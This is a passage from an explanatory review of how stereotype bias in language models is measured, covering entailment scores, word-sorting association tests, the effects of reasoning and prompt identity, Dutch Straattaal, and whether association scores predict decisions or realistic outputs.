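The formula matters here as much as it does for word lists. The scores use the probabilities of "it follows" ($E$), "neither" ($N$) and "it contradicts" ($C$). The main score compares $E$ between the two premises. Another compares $E - C$, and a third compares $E - \tfrac{1}{2}N - C$. Because the three probabilities sum to one, the third is equivalent to comparing $3E - C$, which lies between the other two. Across models, the third score had a squared correlation of 0.96 with the second but only 0.57 with the main one. Of the 28 pairs among eight such scores, only five had a squared correlation above 0.5. No entailment score had a squared correlation above 0.33 with token probability.

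### Meaningful and incidental wording

To find out what drives each measure, Felkner and colleagues calculated the mutual information between a feature of the test, such as whether a sentence contained *straight*, and the difference in log score between the two sentences in a pair. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another. It is the average of the PMI described earlier over all combinations of the two variables' values.

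Scores from a sound test should depend on the model, the debiasing, the targeted group and the type of stereotype, and hardly at all on names, pronouns, templates or the word for the majority group, which the paper calls the counterfactual. The five most informative features for each measure were as follows.

| Measure | Feature | Should it matter? | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Original model, no debiasing | Yes | 0.033 |
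| Token probability | The counterfactual *straight* | Hardly | 0.025 |
| Token probability | Debiasing with tweets | Yes | 0.025 |
| Token probability | The counterfactual *cisgender* | Hardly | 0.015 |
| Token probability | The counterfactual *heterosexual* | Hardly | 0.015 |
| Entailment | The model GPT-2 XL | Yes | 0.037 |
| Entailment | Stereotypes about naturalness | Yes | 0.037 |
| Entailment | The statement "are deviant" | To some extent | 0.026 |
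| Entailment | The counterfactual *straight* | Hardly | 0.023 |
| Entailment | The targeted group *LGBTQ* | Yes | 0.017 |

Token probability varied more with the choice of counterfactual, while entailment varied more with the predicate, the harmful statement itself. (The paper's abstract says entailment is more sensitive to counterfactual wording, but its detailed results show the opposite.) A researcher who uses token probabilities therefore needs to consider the word for the comparison group as well as the evaluative words. *Cis* was especially common among the most extreme differences, probably because it appeared less often in the models' training data than *cisgender* or *straight*.

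However, the counterfactual words also carry information about the targeted group, because *cisgender* is the comparison for transgender and nonbinary people, and *straight* for people of other sexual orientations. Swapping *cis* for *cisgender* while keeping all else the same would separate the two effects.

The values are also hard to compare because a rare feature can't have a high one. If "are deviant" appeared in one of 173 sentences, its mutual information could be at most about 0.036, assuming natural logarithms. A value of 0.026 would then be very high for that feature, while 0.033 for the original models, which make up a third of the data, is only about 5% of the possible maximum.

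### Equivalent questions

Asking a model directly whether it agrees with a stereotype avoids log-probabilities, but the answer can depend on how the question is worded. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 200 stereotypical statements, using five questions with the same meaning. The verdict changed with the wording in 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs.

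Some of this instability is random. Even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable, asking the same question three times produced a change 6.3% of the time, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings, so wording adds about four percentage points. The ranking of the models was mostly stable across wordings, but changing the format of the task, for example from agreeing with a statement to choosing between two sentences, changed it more. Across four formats, the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of models reversed.

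### Sorting words between two names

Because many commercial models don't expose their logits, Bai and colleagues designed the LLM Word Association Test, which needs only a written answer. The prompt contains a shuffled list of words, for example half about family and half about careers. For each word, the model has to "pick a word – Julia or Ben" and "write it after the word".

Write $N(J,F)$ for the number of family words given to Julia, and use $B$ for Ben and $C$ for career words. The score is

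$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(J,F)}{N(J,F)+N(J,C)} + \frac{N(B,C)}{N(B,F)+N(B,C)} - 1.$$

The score is 1 if the model assigns all the family words to Julia and all the career words to Ben, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it gives both names the same mix. The evaluative words are already in the prompt and the model only writes a name, so word base rates don't directly affect the score. A general preference for writing *Ben* doesn't create a bias either, provided it affects both lists equally.

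The paper's worked example uses a different formula, dividing by the length of each list instead of the number of words each name receives. If Julia gets 3 of 7 wedding words and Ben gets 6 of 7 office words, the worked example gives 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29, while the formula above gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The gap is much larger if Julia gets one family word and Ben gets the other 13 words. The formula above then gives 0.54, and the worked example's method gives 0.14.

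Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, for stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The average score was stereotypical for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested, and larger models tended to score higher. GPT-4 had passed conventional tests of open bias. For example, when a question did not give enough information to choose between two groups, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

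The choice of words still affects the score. In one printed answer, GPT-4 sorted seven science subjects and seven humanities subjects between *boy* and *girl*. It gave *boy* five of the sciences plus *philosophy* and *history*, and *girl* five of the humanities plus *biology* and *chemistry*, which scores 0.43. If GPT-4 had sorted the remaining words the same way, leaving out *philosophy* and *history* would have raised the score to 0.71, and leaving out *astronomy* and *geology* would have lowered it to 0.31.

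In another answer, GPT-4 gave all eight positive words to *white* and all eight negative words to *black*, which Bai and colleagues treat as racism. *Black* and *white* are also colours that English has long used as metaphors for bad and good. The association with negative words was weaker for names of African origin, which don't have this second meaning.

GPT-4's results on the new sorting test also agreed only partly with results from the older embedding test. GPT-4's embeddings aren't public, so Bai and colleagues ran the embedding test on two other OpenAI models. Across individual prompts, the two tests' results correlated at 0.36. Averaging the prompts for each stereotype raised the correlation to 0.72. Averaging reduces noise, but the higher correlation also mainly shows that some stereotypes score higher than others on both tests.

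### Reasoning, rules and identity

A request to sort *wedding* and *office* between two names has no right answer, and a model may respond as if it called for stereotypes. *Could you be wrong* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT sorted the words and was then asked the question in the title. Its reply pointed out the bias in its answer and explained that it had interpreted the prompt as calling for stereotypes. One exchange is weak evidence, and a model's account of its own answer may be wrong.

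Letting a model reason before answering changes the score much more in some models than in others. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the sorting test to four families of models, with and without written reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes that had previously produced the most consistent results.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
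|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude scores higher than Gemini without reasoning but far lower with it. The GPT row compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. Llama had no reasoning mode, so the researchers could only ask it to think step by step.

Apsel and Jones also tried words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear near bad things, such as *cause*, or good things, such as *restore*. Reasoning produced no similar drop for these words, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. Some models probably recognize a social stereotype while reasoning and then avoid it. Reasoning made almost no difference to the scores for skin tone, perhaps because *dark* and *light* have so many other meanings.

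Giving the task a correct answer nearly removes the effect in some models. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) followed the original Implicit Association Test more closely. Models had to place each word in the right category, such as career or family, while the categories shared a label with *male* or *female*. Cohen and Kincaid measured how much accuracy fell when the pairing went against the stereotype, and analysed refusals separately. For career and family, accuracy fell by 8.6 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4, 1.7 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 in GPT-5. A model can therefore have stereotypical associations that determine its free choices but barely reduce its accuracy when there is a correct answer. These are different kinds of bias, which is easy to miss because both tests have the same name.

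A sorting score can also depend on a single line of the prompt. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had chatbots sort good and bad words between their own name and a competitor's. The score is the share of words sorted in the chatbot's own favour, so 0.5 means no preference. On the public website, GPT-4o scored 0.98 against Gemini. Through the interface for programmers, which doesn't tell the model its name, it scored 0.53. Adding a line that identified it as ChatGPT raised the score to 0.94, and a line that identified it as Gemini lowered the score to 0.002.

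The words and the model were the same each time, so the preference depends on the identity given in the prompt. This is good evidence that the test responds to a real change in the prompt. It is also a warning for studies of social groups, many of which test a model through its API and then draw conclusions about the product people use. Lehr and colleagues report that the preference extends to evaluations of job candidates.

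### Straattaal

In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) applied the sorting test to Straattaal ("street language"), a youth variety of Dutch with many words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English, such as *doekoe* for money. The models associated its words with people from migrant backgrounds, and the association was stronger in larger and newer models. Dutch speakers made the same association in a conventional Implicit Association Test with 83 participants. The models' answers to direct rating questions also resembled people's.

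Part of the association may have little to do with Straattaal itself. A model that can't define *doekoe* could still assign it to a migrant because the word looks foreign. Scoring only the words a model can define would help separate the two explanations.

An association between Straattaal and migrants isn't necessarily a negative judgement, because Straattaal did emerge among the children of migrants and their neighbours. Harm is more likely if the association affects decisions about speakers. Oldenhof and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bui and colleagues in which models linked speakers of German dialects with adjectives such as *uneducated* and *careless*, and these associations affected simulated hiring decisions. Naming the dialect strengthened the associations, whereas most models in Hofmann and colleagues' study of American English were more favourable when the template named the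 race.

### From associations to decisions

Bai and colleagues paired each sorting test with a decision. In one decision, GPT-4 wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then had to say which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Across the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes affected decisions, though less strongly than they affected sorting. The models refused about 20% of the decisions and none of the sorting tasks.

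In GPT-4, each additional point on the sorting score was associated with 2.68 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. If the model made such decisions half the time at a score of 0, it would make them 73% of the time at a score of 1. The sorting score predicted decisions better than the embedding test did.

This is among the best evidence that word associations predict behaviour, but the test was unusually easy. Bai and colleagues put both tasks in a single prompt, so GPT-4 could see how it had sorted the words when making the decision. The two tasks also used much the same material. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024) reproduces a prompt from an earlier version of the study. The word list in that prompt includes both *wedding* and *management*. A model that had just written *Julia* after *wedding* could give Julia the wedding workshop merely to be consistent.

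GPT-4's decisions were less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the close match between the sorting and decision tasks may make the tasks less realistic, but they take from it the lesson that a bias test predicts decisions better when it resembles them. In a version of Llama 3, they also found that sorting predicted decisions better than embeddings did.

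In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) had 24 models sort words such as *generous* and *greedy* into "self-interest" and "other-interest", then advise a friend on 17 dilemmas, such as whether to keep $100 or donate all of it. The average sorting score was 0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. The correlation between sorting scores and altruistic choices was 0.22, which is not statistically significant.

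The data are too uncertain to support Andric's conclusion that implicit associations don't predict behaviour. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.57, which includes a fairly strong link. Ten of the 24 models scored above 0.9 on the sorting test, which left little variation to correlate with behaviour. The words also made the test too easy, because a model can sort *selfless* and *self-serving* correctly just by knowing what they mean.

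The choices are an imperfect measure of altruism too. In one dilemma, the altruistic answer is to swim out to a drowning stranger instead of waiting for help, but advising a friend to wait may be sensible. Because both measures are flawed, a low correlation between them doesn't show which one is inaccurate.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questions about intentions, such as the intention to categorize people without bias. They then gave the models a sorting test and three other tasks to see whether the answers predicted behaviour. They varied the random seed, system prompt and temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are), and correlated the answers about intentions with behaviour within each model.

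For sorting, the correlation was −0.59, meaning that a model tended to sort more stereotypically in the settings where it stated a firmer intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreement with their theory, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But for the other three tasks, they count a positive correlation as agreement. It is safer to conclude that asking a model about its bias cannot replace testing for it.

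In the same study, a model's stated intentions correlated at 0.47 with how far it gave in to social pressure when the questions and the task were in one conversation, but at −0.07 when they were in separate conversations. Sorting was far more stable, with results in the two setups correlating at 0.98. If this also holds for GPT-4, running Bai and colleagues' two tasks in separate conversations would probably change the sorting scores little, but it might change the decisions and therefore the link between the two.

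### Realistic use

Lum and colleagues argue that researchers should measure bias in the tasks people actually give to models, an approach they call RUTEd (realistic use and tangible effects). They describe most existing benchmarks as "trick tests", contrived situations that bring out stereotypes but provide little evidence about harm.

One of their trick tests is a word-list score. It gives the model an occupation followed by *is*, as in "accountant is", and separately adds up the next-token probabilities of 11 male words and 11 female words. It then rescales the two totals to sum to one, much as RPAM does. The lists include *masculinities* and the non-word *himselves*, and few of the words could sensibly follow "accountant is". Another trick test has the model identify whom a pronoun refers to in a sentence about two occupations.

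For the realistic tests, Lum and colleagues had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for learners of English, each about someone in one of 40 occupations. They then applied the same three measures of gender bias to the trick tests and the written texts: how far the results were from an even split between men and women, whether they leaned male overall, and whether they followed occupational stereotypes.

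Among three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on the trick tests by all three measures. Across the nine combinations of measure and writing task, it was the least biased only twice, while a model picked at random would be the least biased three times on average. Four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM showed a similar pattern. Seven models from two families are too few for a precise estimate, and the nine combinations aren't independent, but a trick test that predicted bias in the writing tasks well should have done better than this.

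Results also differed between the realistic tasks. The model with the least biased stories didn't necessarily write the least biased exercises. Lum and colleagues infer that each use needs its own test. This weakens the case that word lists are especially poor measures, because by the same standard a test of bedtime stories is a poor measure of bias in language exercises.

Lum and colleagues point out that if a model completes "accountant is" thousands of times, the share of completions that begin with *he* approaches the probability of *he*. A written answer is therefore no more realistic than a logit if the prompt is the same. A test's realism depends on the task, so the written ratings that agreed with RPAM and the job and sentencing predictions in the dialect study provide little evidence about ordinary use.

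Behavioural tests also depend on the researcher's choices. Lum and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't base their prompts on a systematic review of what users write, and they added "Once upon a time" after trials showed that it made the models start a story. They scored the texts with another word list. They labelled a text male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and left out texts with no such pronouns, such as a story that used *they* throughout. A story about a girl and her father could therefore count as male.

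Gan and colleagues measured how much the verdict depends on the scoring method. The eight models chose an answer and explained it in about 8,000 responses, and three of the same models judged whether each explanation endorsed the stereotype. The choice and the explanation led to different verdicts 34.2% of the time. A forced choice may require a model to pick the stereotypical option even when its explanation rejects the stereotype, so neither verdict is automatically right.

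They also estimated how much varying the prompts improves a study's accuracy. As a reference, they took each model's average over 360 prompt templates and all 200 statements. They then simulated smaller studies with 200 responses per model. Using one template for every response gave an average error of 10.6 percentage points, and spreading the responses at random over the templates reduced it to 1.9 points. The share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 20.6% to 4.8%. The reference is an average over templates that the researchers chose, so a bias shared by all the templates would not show up as an error.
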